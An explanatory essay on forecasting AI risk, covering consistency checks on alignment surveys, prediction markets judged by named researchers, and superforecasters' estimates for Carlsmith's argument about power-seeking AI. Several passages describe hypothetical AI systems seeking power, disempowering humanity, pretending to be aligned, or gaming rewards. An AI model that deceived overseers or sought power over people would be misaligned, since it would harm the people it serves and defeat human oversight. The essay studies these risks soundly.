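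The critic found it hard to believe that a small community had a 43% chance of solving alignment while every other way of avoiding disaster had a combined chance of only 7%. Those other ways included the worry being mistaken and the engineers building the systems solving the problem themselves. People who build AI always put some effort into making it do what they want, if only because a system that doesn't is useless. And if alignment is easy enough for a small community to have a 43% chance of solving it, the critic argued, other people should have a fair chance too.

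The forecaster said they had answered quickly and might have made a silly mistake, but on reflection stood by the 7%. They thought that without the community, less capable people would make a smaller, half-hearted effort, and that the 53% might be too optimistic. Another commenter lowered their answer after realizing they had misread the question about the community stopping as describing a world in which nobody cared about safety at all. The reader who had put catastrophe at 40% similarly cut their figure for a world without the community from 70% to 60%, because only the *current* community would stop. This reduced the implied share of catastrophes that the community would prevent from 43% to 33%.

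None of these pairs was inconsistent. The two questions describe different circumstances, and no law of probability connects 93% to 53%. The arithmetic only combined two numbers that people had chosen separately into a third that they could argue about. This was still useful because it exposed a misreading that nobody had noticed from the percentages alone.

### Wording errors

The growth question originally contained a mistake. It was about when world GDP *growth* would double, and a commenter pointed out that growth doubles whenever it goes from 0.5% a year to 1%. An ordinary recovery from a recession can do that within a year, without AI. Amandango confirmed the mistake ("I did actually mean world GDP"), added corrected versions, and left the old ones up because people had already answered them.

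Sempere's snapshot includes both versions. The corrected growth question stood at 61.1%, from 33 people, and the misworded one at 47.4%, from 28. Different groups answered, so the wording may not explain the whole gap of nearly 14 points. But 47% would be surprisingly low if everyone had taken the words literally, since the growth rate often doubles from one year to the next. Some readers probably took them literally while others answered the question that was intended. The error hardly shows up in a consistency check, because the three misworded questions imply a 44% chance of catastrophe, only three points from the figure implied by the corrected set.

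In the comments, Alex Turner added a question on whether people would learn of a case of "catastrophic deceptive misalignment" before AGI. He had in mind an AI that pretended to be aligned, got caught, and killed or nearly killed at least a few people as a result. One forecaster had assumed something closer to the usual sense of a global catastrophic risk, with deaths in the hundreds of thousands. Turner's follow-up question asked whether the share of AI research money going to alignment would rise by more than half in the two years after such a case. That many deaths might well have that effect, but a hospital system that somebody stops just before it gives a few patients a fatal dose might change nothing. The forecaster said that their answer to the follow-up had been far too high, and Turner agreed that "nearly-deadly accident" would have been a better phrase. The crowd averages, 57% for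 the discovery and 40% for the funding increase, combine answers about accidents of very different sizes.

Three questions about scaling, the practice of improving AI with more computing power, more data and larger models, look inconsistent too. Readers gave a 42.8% chance that scaling would stop improving AI before AGI. Amandango had defined this to mean that either people become unable to scale any further or they can still scale but the gains level off. Readers gave the first 24.5% and the second 31.6%, which add up to 56%. Some may have expected both to happen at different times, despite the definition. The groups also differed, with 57 people answering the general question and 52 answering each of the others. The averages also seem to include every entry, even ones that people later changed.

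Another set of questions was about how many more insights "on a similar level to deep learning" AGI would need: none, one to three, or more than three. Only one of these can be true, so a person's probabilities for them shouldn't add up to more than 100%. One commenter asked what such an insight would look like, and suggested a replacement for backpropagation, the standard method of training neural networks, as an example. Another thought deep learning was so important that they were surprised how many people expected AGI to need more insights of that size. Two people could therefore both give answers that add up to 100% while counting quite different things as insights.

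### Consistency as a stand-in for accuracy

Consistency would be a useful test of forecasts that nobody can score for decades if consistent forecasters also tended to be accurate. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested this link on eight language models, using questions that resolved after the models' training data ended. They asked each model sets of linked questions, one at a time, and compared its inconsistency with its Brier score.

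One of their two measures of inconsistency is the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecaster. Take the imaginary reader with answers of 39%, 55%, 32% and 41%, who will bet at those odds. The trader sells them a share for 39 cents that pays $1 if AGI causes a catastrophe. To cover that dollar, the trader buys two conditional shares from them, one for 32 cents that is good only if growth is gradual and one for 41 cents that is good only if it is sudden, with a refund otherwise. The trader is now 7 cents up if growth is gradual and 2 cents down if it is sudden. Selling the reader a promise of 9 cents in the gradual case, for about 5 cents, evens this out, and the trader makes about 3 cents either way. (If AGI kills everyone before growth speeds up, both conditional shares are refunded and the trader loses 56 cents, so the profit is guaranteed only when there really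 are just two cases.)

On questions from Metaculus and Manifold, the most informative check was whether the chance of one event, times the chance of a second given the first, equals the chance of both. Inconsistency on this check had a correlation of 0.92 with the Brier score, where a higher score means worse forecasts. On questions generated from news articles, the correlation was 0.71. The identity that the LessWrong reader used had much lower correlations, 0.20 and −0.11. On the other measure, which compares the inconsistency with what random sampling would produce, its correlation was 0.77 on the first set of questions and 0.06 on the second.

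One weakness of the LessWrong identity is that a forecaster who answers 50% to everything passes it, because half of 50% plus half of 50% is 50%. That forecaster fails the more informative check, because their answer for both events happening would be 50% when it should be half of 50%, or 25%. Someone who puts catastrophe at 1% in every case also passes the LessWrong identity, as does someone who puts it at 85% in every case, so passing it doesn't show which of them is right.

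The high correlations also call for caution. Paleka and colleagues point out that better models tend to be both more consistent and better at forecasting, so consistency need not cause accuracy. They also tried to make a model more accurate by adjusting its answers to be consistent with each other. The adjusted forecasts did better on the consistency checks used for the adjustment, but neither their consistency on other checks nor their accuracy reliably improved. This is a reason to doubt that the LessWrong reader's forecast improved when it changed from 41% to 47.6%.

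The models answered each question separately, so agreement between their answers was some evidence of a stable view of the world. Agreement was weaker evidence for a LessWrong reader, who saw all the questions on one page and could use a calculator to make the answers agree. Paleka and colleagues have also built 3,000 consistency checks from questions that resolve by 2028. Once those questions resolve, researchers can test whether the more consistent models were also more accurate over several years.

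## Alignment questions settled by a named person's judgement

The question about researchers' agreement in the November 2020 list came from a competition Ought held that July. No instrument can measure whether a piece of alignment research has succeeded, and nobody keeps statistics on how many AGI researchers share the safety community's worries. Ought therefore let one person's opinion settle the question. Rohin Shah, then at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, published a forecast of when most AGI researchers would agree with safety concerns. Contestants tried to change his forecast and to predict what it would be after he had read everyone's arguments.

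### Predicting Rohin Shah

Shah defined agreement through an imaginary survey. Each year he would talk about safety with the 1,000 best-paid AI researchers in industry and the 1,000 most-cited in academia, and then answer three questions about each of them:

1. Is this person's work related to AGI?
2. Does this person broadly understand the safety community's main concerns?
3. Does this person agree that at least one concern remains unsolved, and that nobody should build superintelligent AGI before someone solves it?

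Forecasters had to predict the first year in which at least half of the researchers with a yes to the first question had a yes to all three. If that never happened, for instance because an AI had killed everyone, the answer was "after 2100". To count as understanding the concerns, a researcher had to know about reward gaming (an AI scoring well by exploiting a flaw in its reward), instrumental convergence (the idea, familiar from Turner's conjecture, that power helps with nearly any goal) and the difficulty of teaching a machine human values.

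The phrase "build superintelligent AGI" was still ambiguous, and one commenter asked what it covered. The commenter thought that almost no researcher would agree to wait if it included foundational theory, but that well over half probably agreed already if it meant only the last stage of training a working system. Shah meant the last stage.

The competition didn't require anyone to carry out the survey, which would take Shah 1,000 hours a year at half an hour per conversation. Shah spent about 30 minutes on his first forecast and set aside two to five hours for a second one after reading the comments. The second forecast served as the correct answer.

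Ought offered two $200 prizes. One went to the most accurate prediction of Shah's second forecast. For the other, Shah rated each comment from 0 to 5 by how much it had changed his thinking, and Ought drew a winner at random. A comment rated 5 was five times as likely to win as one rated 1.

To measure accuracy, Ought used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how far one probability distribution lies from another. Take Shah's second forecast as the reference. If he gives probability pᵢ to period i and a contestant gives it qᵢ, the divergence is

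Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ).

It measures how far the contestant's expected logarithmic score would fall below Shah's if Shah's probabilities were right. It is zero when the two forecasts are identical.

Shah raised his probability that most AGI researchers already agreed from 0.1% to 3%, and his probability for "after 2100 or never" from 35% to 40%. If everything in between is treated as one period, a contestant who copied his first forecast would have had a divergence of 0.081. Correcting only the 35% to 40% would have reduced it to 0.074, while correcting only the 0.1% to 3% would have reduced it to 0.005. The change from 0.1% to 3% was smaller in percentage points but mattered far more because it was a thirtyfold increase.

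Part of that change corrected a mistake. When a contestant objected that 0.1% was too confident, Shah agreed. He remembered meaning 1% and was puzzled to find the lower figure in his notes. A contestant could therefore gain a lot by noticing Shah's careless mistake, without knowing anything about AI researchers.

Ethan Perez won the accuracy prize with a prediction that went against his own view of the evidence. He thought Shah should move his dates about five years later, because many AGI researchers worked in areas such as language processing, where people seldom thought about safety. But the other comments were more optimistic than Shah, so Perez predicted that Shah would become more optimistic too. He estimated the size of the shift partly from the number of comments and their upvotes. He quadrupled the chance for 2020–2022 and cut the chance for "after 2100" by a tenth. Shah raised the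 "after 2100" figure, but the other contestants had cut it by more than Perez did.

Jacob Pfau won the draw. He had gone through the 20 most-cited AI researchers, picked out nine who might qualify, and guessed that seven of them would say yes to Shah's third question. He later realised he had misread the fraction by leaving out AGI researchers who didn't understand the concerns, and he lowered his estimate of current agreement to about a third. Shah still found a new point in Pfau's comments, that journalists and others may ask prominent researchers about AI safety and so give them a reason to read up on it. Several other arguments influenced him less because he had already thought of them.

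The accuracy prize also distorted the incentives, because only the best entry won money. Someone unsure what Shah will think minimises their expected divergence by reporting the average of the forecasts they consider possible. But one contestant admitted trying to maximise their chance of coming first rather than their expected accuracy.

Ought hoped that such contests could save experts work. Shah would study the arguments closely for one question in ten, and for the other nine he would skim them and adopt the predicted forecast. If contestants couldn't tell which question he would study, they would have a reason to try hard on all ten. But in the one trial, adopting even the winning prediction would have lowered his probability for "after 2100 or never", whereas several hours of his own thinking raised it.

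### Markets on research programmes

In 2022 the alignment researcher John Wentworth looked on Manifold for forecasts that could help him decide what to work on. Almost all the questions he found were about when AI would reach some level of ability, and another forecast of AI timelines would rarely change his daily work. He wanted to know which recent papers on the inner workings of neural networks would look correct and important in a year or two, and whether somebody else would prove a certain conjecture if he didn't work on it. More generally, he wanted to know what he, or somebody whose judgement he found informative, would later wish he had paid attention to or given up sooner.

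Wentworth thought the shortage of relevant questions on forecasting sites was a bigger obstacle for alignment research, at least for now, than weak incentives for accuracy, which critics of these sites usually worry about. He suggested that people fairly new to the field list some research directions, promise to give their honest opinion of each in a few years, and open a market on what that opinion would be.

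In October 2022, the Manifold user tailcalled created markets on four alignment research programmes, to be settled by tailcalled's own judgement. In *Will tailcalled think that the Natural Abstractions alignment research program has achieved …?*, tailcalled promised to decide after four years whether there had been "any important good results". Wentworth had also suggested ranking the programmes, or asking how tractable each would look. But Manifold limited tailcalled to five free markets and offered no ranking format, so tailcalled asked only whether each programme had produced important results, yes or no.

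tailcalled later added a fifth programme. Accrue's *Manifold Creator*, a listing of tailcalled's markets, showed these prices in June 2026, four months before the deadline of 20 October:

| Programme | Main idea | Price of Yes | Traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief State Geometry | Networks represent their uncertainty about hidden facts as geometric patterns | 24% | 24 |
| Brain-Like AGI | Researchers should prepare for AGI that learns and acts on the same principles as the human brain | 22% | 20 |
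| Shard Theory | An agent's values consist of many drives that training reinforced in different situations | 14% | 22 |
| Natural Abstractions | Any good way of learning about the world arrives at the same simple concepts | 13% | 31 |
| Infrabayesianism | Agents need a mathematics of reasoning for worlds too complex for any of their hypotheses | 10% | 22 |

When the first four markets opened, tailcalled guessed roughly that those programmes would produce a total of 2.2 important findings. If findings were independent and evenly spread, each programme would have had about a 42% chance of at least one. In June 2026 the four market probabilities averaged 15%. Most of the research that tailcalled would judge had appeared by then, and much of the remaining uncertainty was about how tailcalled would judge it.

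Traders understood that the outcome depended on one person's judgement. One offered to put 15,000 mana on No in the natural abstractions market if the price reached 38%, or 50,000 if it reached 50%, but first wanted to talk to tailcalled about "their current feelings on this". That conversation might have made the price a better forecast of tailcalled's verdict without adding to what people knew about natural abstractions. Another user, who had subsidised the market to attract traders, thought the subsidy had been a mistake because nobody seemed to respond, and was tempted to push the price to an extreme to see whether anyone was watching.

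Even a well-informed price on a verdict mixes the chance of success with the judge's standards. Suppose a programme has a 30% chance of producing something important. A generous judge who would recognise 90% of real successes, but also credit 40% of failures, says Yes with probability

0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 55%.

A strict judge who would recognise half of the successes and credit 2% of failures has only a 16% chance of saying Yes, so traders could pay 13 cents for natural abstractions and still think fairly well of the work. Comparing programmes under one judge partly solves this problem, as long as the judge is equally strict with all of them. tailcalled had written in the rules that natural abstractions seemed to have slowed down or got stuck, so traders at least knew the judge's initial view.

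The arrangement was also somewhat circular, because tailcalled planned to ask researchers such as Wentworth and Steven Byrnes for advice before deciding. Natural abstractions is Wentworth's own research programme, and brain-like AGI is Byrnes's. The price was meant to help Wentworth decide where to put his effort, but it was partly a forecast of the advice he would give tailcalled.

Pfau copied the format in *Will Jacob Pfau think that the Eliciting Latent Knowledge research program has …?*, with the same deadline and himself as judge. Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of getting a model to report what it "knows", such as that someone has tampered with a camera whose picture looks normal. Pfau was building a benchmark for the problem, but warned that beating current methods on it would very probably not be enough for a Yes. He would also answer No if solving the problem came to seem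 much less important for AI safety than it had in 2022. The market's 31% probability in October 2025 therefore reflected forecasts of both the research results and whether Pfau would still consider the problem important.

### The Superalignment market

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment and gave it four years to solve the core technical challenges of aligning superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. The outcome of *Will Superalignment succeed, according to Eliezer Yudkowsky?*, a Manifold market with 108 traders, depended on the judgement of one of the field's best-known pessimists, who has argued for many years that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. One trader said they could not think of any uncertain market that deserved a lower price.

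When traders asked about the rules, the market's creator said they would annul the question if Yudkowsky died, though a successor chosen by Yudkowsky might judge it instead. The "core technical challenges" were those recognised by Yudkowsky rather than OpenAI. A trader then suggested that the answer might already be No, since the question would also resolve No if the team pursued a separate direction unlikely to solve alignment. The creator refused to resolve it on those grounds, because that rule was meant for a team that had abandoned alignment altogether.

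The market ended three years early because of the same sentence in the rules, under which the question would resolve No if the team dissolved or reorganised and Yudkowsky didn't believe it had yet succeeded. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after both of its leaders resigned. A trader who had just bought 10,000 mana of No asked for a resolution. The creator wanted to hear from Yudkowsky directly but accepted a post that Yudkowsky had retweeted, and resolved the question No on 20 May.

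Few people would dispute that answer, but it is almost no evidence about the quality of the team's research. A decision about how OpenAI organised its staff determined the timing. The team might have been making good progress when it broke up, and the answer would still have been No if its former members had solved the whole problem elsewhere in 2026.

A similar clause settled a related market three days earlier. *Will OpenAI's Superalignment project produce a significant breakthrough in alignment research …?* required an advance as significant for alignment as the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, was for deep learning. Its creator listed examples, such as detecting a deceptively aligned language model and learning how the deception develops during training, and kept the right to accept others on an "I know it when I see it" basis. Because the criteria were subjective,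 the creator promised not to bet. Manifold allows creators to trade in their own markets, so without such a promise a creator could buy cheap shares and then resolve the market in their own favour.

Forecasters can avoid relying on Yudkowsky's judgement by asking about a public statement. In June 2026, 218 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will OpenAI announce that it has solved the core technical challenges …?* gave a 1% chance that the company would do so by 30 June 2027. OpenAI in effect judges its own work, which is a lower bar than convincing Yudkowsky, and it could announce a solution prematurely.

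### Asking a panel in 2029

With a larger panel, the answer depends less on one person's quirks, and no trader can learn it from a private chat. Metaculus' *What percentage of AI alignment experts surveyed in 2029 will consider alignment …?* (2025) asks forecasters what share of experts will call the alignment techniques of the time sufficient. A forecast of 20% therefore means that a fifth of the experts will say so, not that alignment has a 20% chance of working. The question opened in January 2025 and should resolve in January 2030.

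The median began at 23.6%, with 14 forecasters. By July 2025, with 33 forecasters, it was 30.6%, and the combined forecast gave only a 50% chance that the share would fall between 15.8% and 51.5%. The median on Metaculus was 40.6% that September. By June 2026, with 37 forecasters, it had fallen to 19.8%.

The median's rise and fall may partly reflect forecasters' changing hopes for alignment in response to events, but people dropping out could also have moved it. Forecasts on Metaculus lapse unless they are reconfirmed, in this case after about six months, so many of the people behind the July figure could have been missing from the September one without having changed their minds. With so few forecasters, a handful of departures can move the median by several points.

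The experts' answers will also depend on who receives the survey, which was the objection to CaML's panel. A survey that over-represented staff at AI companies would have a different bias. People who decide that existing techniques are sufficient have less reason to stay in alignment research, so the remaining experts may be more pessimistic than the whole group of people who have studied the subject. The word "sufficient" is also ambiguous, because an expert might think the techniques adequate for the models of 2029 but hopeless for superintelligence.

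An earlier proposal relied on judges to interpret such evidence. *AI safety forecasting questions* (2023), a list whose authors recommended it to the funder Open Philanthropy, suggested a "resolution council" that would give subjective answers where no other source existed. The EA Forum version, *Long list of AI questions*, included a question on whether at least 85% of alignment researchers would consider alignment solved by various dates from 2028 to 2042. The council would give its best estimate, probably guided by a survey. Because "alignment" is vague, the list also proposed asking about "intent alignment", roughly whether an AI is trying to do what its operator wants.

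If each of five experts on a council spent as long on a question as Shah had set aside for his second forecast, 50 questions would take between 500 and 1,250 hours. A survey spreads the work over more people, but each person gives the question much less thought.

### Measuring research without a judge

Geodesic, a new AI safety company, tried to do without a judge when it set up Manifold markets in October 2025 to choose three of nine research projects for a training programme in Cambridge. *AI Safety Research Futarchy* takes its name from a proposal by the economist Robin Hanson, in which people bet on the results of each possible decision and the organisers choose the most promising one. Traders predicted separately whether each project would lead to a LessWrong post with at least 50 upvotes, a post with at least 150, a paper within nine months, or a paper that would get into a leading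 conference or collect ten citations within a year. Geodesic planned to pick the projects with the best average and reverse all trades on the rest.

Anyone can check these results, and most are available within two years, but they are odd measures of whether research makes AI safer. A post can get upvotes for being entertaining, and a finding that saves other researchers from a dead end may get hardly any citations.

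The average is also flawed because some of the questions count only if a post or paper appears. Suppose two projects do equally well on upvotes. One has a 30% chance of producing a paper, which would then have a 70% chance of acceptance and a 70% chance of ten citations. The other has a 90% chance of producing a paper, which would then have a 35% chance of each. The first has a higher average on these three questions, 57% against 53%, but a 21% chance of producing an accepted paper, compared with 32% for the second.

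A commenter also worried that using upvotes as a target would encourage people to write for upvotes. Geodesic replied that the students and their mentors gained nothing extra from a popular post, and that combining several measures made each one harder to exploit. This answer is reasonable for nine projects, but Geodesic accepted that the problem could grow if many funders copied the method.

A judge can avoid these traps by asking directly whether the research was any good. The judge can give credit for a discovery that nobody thought of when writing the rules, and can ignore a popular post with nothing in it. A judge can also say whether a method would have worked if anyone had tested it, which would have helped with the imaginary question about AUP and household robots, where a change of fashion could produce a No. Precise rules don't remove the need for judgement either. *Mantic Monday*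 points out that with thousands of markets resolving every month, at least one will probably depend on an edge case that somebody has to decide.

A named judge is most useful when the person who needs the forecast already trusts that judge. Shah wanted to know what he would think if he had seen more evidence, so a forecast of his own opinion was what he needed. Wentworth had a similar use in mind. A stranger who reads that the natural abstractions question stands at 13% learns much less, unless they have some idea of how good tailcalled's judgement is.

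A judge is also of little use without better information than the forecasters had. By 2026, tailcalled could read four years of papers published since the markets opened. But *Long list of AI questions* also asks how much risk of extinction or permanent AI takeover would come from the first training run ten or a hundred times the size of GPT-4's. It concedes that asking a council to judge this rather defeats the point, because the council "wouldn't necessarily have more information than other forecasters".

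## Superforecasters on the premises of the power-seeking argument

Forecasters can break a question that will have no answer for decades into steps and see where they disagree. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, did this for the argument that Thorstad questions, in which AI systems seek power over humans. Carlsmith, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, set out six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true. In 2022 and 2023, Good Judgment had superforecasters estimate probabilities for the same premises.

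### Six premises

The argument is about what Carlsmith calls APS systems, short for advanced, planning and strategically aware. Such a system beats the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as science, military strategy or persuasion. It makes plans and carries them out, and it understands fairly accurately what it could do with power over people. The premises are that, by 2070:

1. It will be possible and affordable to build APS systems (65%).
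2. There will be strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. It will be much harder to build APS systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to deploy (40%).
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in ways that together cause more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).
5. This power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity (40%).
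6. The disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe (95%).

Multiplying them gives

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051,

or about 5%.

The third premise compares the difficulty of building a system that doesn't seek power with the difficulty of building one that does but looks safe enough to deploy. Carlsmith expected it to be very hard to build a system that would never seek power in any situation, but a system only has to behave in the situations it actually meets, and its makers can limit its abilities and monitor it. He was also unsure how often a dangerous system would look safe enough to deploy. People have time to react between the events of the fourth premise and those of the fifth. The trillion dollars of damage in the fourth premise is roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, and Carlsmith thought damage on that scale might lead to recalls, new laws or international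 bans, much as nuclear accidents led some countries to cut back on nuclear power. The sixth premise would be false if the AI systems in charge created a good future.

Carlsmith did not think he had worded the premises precisely enough for a prediction market. When he used his most optimistic and most pessimistic numbers, the overall probability ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He regarded 5% as a minimum, since an AI could take over without all six premises being true. For example, somebody might accidentally deploy a dangerous system that didn't look attractive to deploy. He would have added a percentage point or two for such cases.

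### Good Judgment's exercise

The FTX Future Fund, the charitable arm of a cryptocurrency exchange, came up with the idea of a superforecaster review in 2022. After the exchange collapsed, Carlsmith's employer, Open Philanthropy, took over the funding and recommended a $231,000 contract with Good Judgment. Nobody could have paid the forecasters for accuracy at the time, because the earliest deadline on any question was 2043.

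Twenty-one superforecasters, ten of whom Good Judgment classed as AI experts, read the report and filled in a questionnaire. It was very similar to one that Open Philanthropy had given to a dozen specialist reviewers, mostly philosophers and AI safety researchers. The specialists' version, *Alignment report reviewer questions*, asked for "rough subjective probabilities" and acknowledged that the claims were imprecise.

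The superforecasters first worked alone, in September 2022. Good Judgment then posted the questions on a platform where they could challenge each other's views and revise their answers, and other superforecasters added forecasts. It reopened the questions in May 2023 for a final round and took the median of everyone's most recent forecasts as the group's answer.

| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Specialists, median | Superforecasters alone, 2022 | Superforecasters as a group, 2023 |
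|---|---|---|---|---|
| APS systems possible and affordable | 65% | 70% | 67.5% | 80% |
| Strong incentives | 80% | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Alignment much harder | 40% | 57.5% | 50% | 58% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 50% | 13.5% | 5% |
| Existential catastrophe | 95% | 85% | 76.5% | 40% |
| All six | 5% | about 3% | 0.3% | 1% |

The group found each of the first three premises more likely than Carlsmith did. It thought that powerful planning systems would probably be feasible, that people would want to build them, and that building safe ones would probably be harder than building unsafe ones. Multiplying the group's medians for the first four premises gives a rough estimate of about 10% for the chance of a trillion dollars' worth of damage from power-seeking AI by 2070, compared with 13.5% from Carlsmith's figures. Most of the remaining disagreement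 is about what happens after such damage. Carlsmith gave a 40% chance that it would grow into the disempowerment of humanity, and the group gave 5%.

Comparing 1% with 5% also understates the gap, because Carlsmith had raised his estimate to more than 10% in May 2022, four months before the superforecasters gave their first answers.

On the last premise, the 2022 median was 20% among superforecasters who were AI experts and 96.5%, close to Carlsmith's figure, among the others. With about ten people in each group, the difference might be chance. Some of the low answers could also be misreadings, because someone who finds disempowerment far-fetched may carry that doubt into a question that assumes it has happened. One AI expert gave disempowerment a 0.1% chance, and gave catastrophe the same chance if disempowerment happened. But people can also disagree about the premise without misreading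 it. One of the specialists, Leopold Aschenbrenner, answered 50% because he thought that systems nobody had managed to correct would probably have only subtly wrong values, and perhaps better ones than ours.

### Why the medians don't multiply

The group's medians for the last three premises multiply to 0.5% (0.25 × 0.05 × 0.40). Including the first three premises lowers the product to 0.2%. Yet the group's median for the whole argument was 1%.

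This can happen even if every forecaster is perfectly consistent. Suppose three people consider two premises:

| | First premise | Second premise | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| Ben | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| Cal | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Median | 10% | 10% | 9% |

Multiplying the two medians gives 1%, but the median for both premises together is 9%. Ann and Ben each doubt only one premise. Multiplying the medians combines their doubts as if one person held both, and that person would be far more sceptical than either of them.

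Multiplying the medians can also overstate the group's median total. If Cal gives 90% to both premises, the medians multiply to 81%, while the median for both together is still 9%. Both errors appear in Good Judgment's numbers. In 2022 the six medians multiplied to 0.9%, three times the median total, but by May 2023 they multiplied to a fifth of it. The specialists' medians multiply to 9%, while their median total is about 3%. To find out what a group thinks of a whole argument, it is therefore better to use each member's total than to multiply the group's medians for the parts.

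In 2022 most forecasters gave a total equal to the product of their six answers, but some did not. One AI expert's answers multiply to 0.007%, but that person gave a total of 5%. Another's multiply to 0.4%, but the total was 15%. Both fail by a wide margin the consistency check that correlated most strongly with accuracy in the tests on language models. These two may have distrusted the chain of premises and estimated the total directly, or they may have treated the later premises as if they didn't depend on the earlier ones.

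### Forecasts of AGI and loss of control

Good Judgment also asked its superforecasters about AGI without using Carlsmith's chain of premises. In May 2023 they gave a 12% chance that AGI would exist by 2043, 40% by 2070 and 60% by 2100. They gave a 6% chance that, if AGI existed by 2070, losing control of it would drive humanity extinct or drastically curtail its future by 2200.

Multiplying the 40% by the 6% gives 2.4%, more than twice the group's total for Carlsmith's argument. The two figures are compatible because the 2.4% covers 130 more years and doesn't require a trillion dollars of damage along the way. The gap between an 80% chance of APS systems by 2070 and a 40% chance of AGI is harder to explain. Both answers could be right, since an APS system needs to excel only at some powerful tasks and the premise requires only that people *could* build one, but Carlsmith wondered whether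 the definitions differed enough to justify a factor of two.

### Whether a chain of premises biases the answer

The superforecasters' questionnaire included one question that most of the specialists had not seen, about whether the forecaster's total would have been different if they had estimated it directly instead of multiplying. The worry behind it is the multiple-stage fallacy, in which a person can make almost any claim look unlikely by cutting it into enough steps, giving each a moderate probability and multiplying. People are reluctant to say 98% about anything, and they find it hard to imagine fully that all the earlier steps have come true.

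Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, pressed this objection. Nate Soares ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that expects superhuman AI to be catastrophic by default. He took a shorter version of the argument from Carlsmith's own appendix, with three premises:

| By 2070 | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| APS systems are possible and affordable | 65% | 85% |
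| Safe ones are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive | 35% | 95% |
| The dangerous ones disempower humanity, catastrophically | 20% | 95% |
| All three | about 5% | 77% |

Soares thought that even 77% was probably too low, partly because he had not fully corrected for the fallacy himself.

A cautious person who answers 50% to every question will estimate a 1.6% chance of catastrophe from six premises and 12.5% from three. But if the same person is told that humanity will survive only if three things all go right, the same answers give survival a 12.5% chance and catastrophe 87.5%. Answering 50% each time lowers the probability of whichever outcome requires every step in the chain. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* distinguishes conjunctive models, in which a catastrophe needs all of several conditions, from disjunctive models, in which any one of them is enough.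 Soares argued that survival is the outcome that needs many things to go right, so an honest estimate should at least reconcile a chain leading to catastrophe with a chain leading to survival.

He also argued that the probabilities of the later premises should rise steeply once the earlier ones are granted. The future usually surprises people, so if it follows the first few steps someone predicted, that person probably understood something, and their remaining predictions deserve more trust. Carlsmith agreed, and suggested some hidden factors that could make the premises correlated, such as very rapid AI progress or civilisation being generally incompetent at responding to danger.

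But he didn't accept that splitting an argument into steps is a mistake, because some claims do require many things to be true. His example was a prediction that next New Year's Day you'll be struck by lightning while a shark eats you, shortly after you win the lottery. Anyone who judges that prediction as a whole, without multiplying the probabilities of its parts, will probably overestimate its likelihood. He thought a short argument can leave necessary steps unstated, just as a long one can add needless ones, and that the skill is in splitting the argument at the real uncertainties. One commenter on his report added that good forecasters split questions all the time, because people tend to overestimate the chance that something dramatic follows from an alarming first step.

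Carlsmith replied that humanity might survive even if one of the conditions in Soares's survival chain failed. For example, a research community that isn't very competent could still solve alignment if the problem turned out to be easy.

Carlsmith had already tried to guard against the bias. His appendix includes the version with three premises and others that argue for safety, with premises such as "APS systems won't be possible". All of them give a probability of about 5% for catastrophe, or 95% for avoiding it. But this is weak evidence that the format doesn't matter, because he deliberately made his probabilities consistent across the versions and was already used to thinking in six steps. Randomly assigning forecasters to different versions and comparing their overall probabilities would be more informative.

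The forecaster Eli Lifland, one of the specialist reviewers, thought the chain led people to ask the wrong question, which was how likely a particular AI system is to take over. Humanity's safety depends on reaching a state in which *nobody* deploys a system that does. If twenty developers each independently had a 95% chance of never releasing such a system, there would be only a 36% chance that none of them ever did. Lifland compared reaching that state to playing a strategy board game, where good players aim for positions from which they can expect to win and don't merely try to avoid losing. Carlsmith agreed that the state matters, but thought that forecasting a good outcome in general would involve too many other issues, such as people misusing well-behaved AI and disasters unrelated to AI.

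Lifland nevertheless answered Carlsmith's six questions, giving 65%, 90%, 75%, 90%, 80% and 95%, which multiply to 30%, six times Carlsmith's total. Splitting the argument into a chain of premises may well lower people's estimates, but it doesn't guarantee a low one.

### Specialists and other forecasters

Specialists who read the same report disagreed far more widely than the superforecasters' summary figure might suggest. David Thorstad put the overall probability at 0.00002%, and Soares put it above 77%, nearly four million times higher. Thorstad gave only a 0.1% chance to the premise that alignment would be much harder, and wanted a stronger argument that AI systems would seek power at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected APS systems by about 2030, put the overall probability at 65%.

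In 2022, 18 superforecasters gave definite totals, which ranged from zero to 15%. Even the answers above zero differed by a factor of millions, since one was 0.000002%. Five of the 18 gave totals at or above Carlsmith's original figure of 5%. Knowledge of AI doesn't seem to explain who was worried, since the median was 0.15% among the ten AI experts and 0.35% among the others who gave a number.

The two panels differed most clearly over disempowerment. The specialists' median was 50%, compared with 13.5% among superforecasters working alone and 5% for the later group. Soares's reasons help explain the high figures. He thought there was only a narrow range of ability in which an AI could do a trillion dollars of damage but people could still stop it. He also expected governments and companies to respond badly to any warning, and pointed out that Covid-19 had not led the world to ban research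 that makes viruses more dangerous. Aschenbrenner, who gave disempowerment 20%, thought correction would be fairly easy if progress was gradual, because many actors would hold power and could use AI to help defend themselves.

This is probably the most important factual disagreement in the exercise, and there are no past trillion-dollar AI disasters from which to estimate how often they get worse.

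Some of the spread may come from the wording. In his answers to *Alignment report reviewer questions*, Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, called the report much clearer than most writing on the subject but still found it hard to put a probability on its central claim because he wasn't sure what counted as disempowerment. He asked whether a world in which digital copies of human minds hold all the power would qualify, and could see a case for either answer. Carlsmith said it would depend on whether the copies count as human and how deliberately people had made the change.

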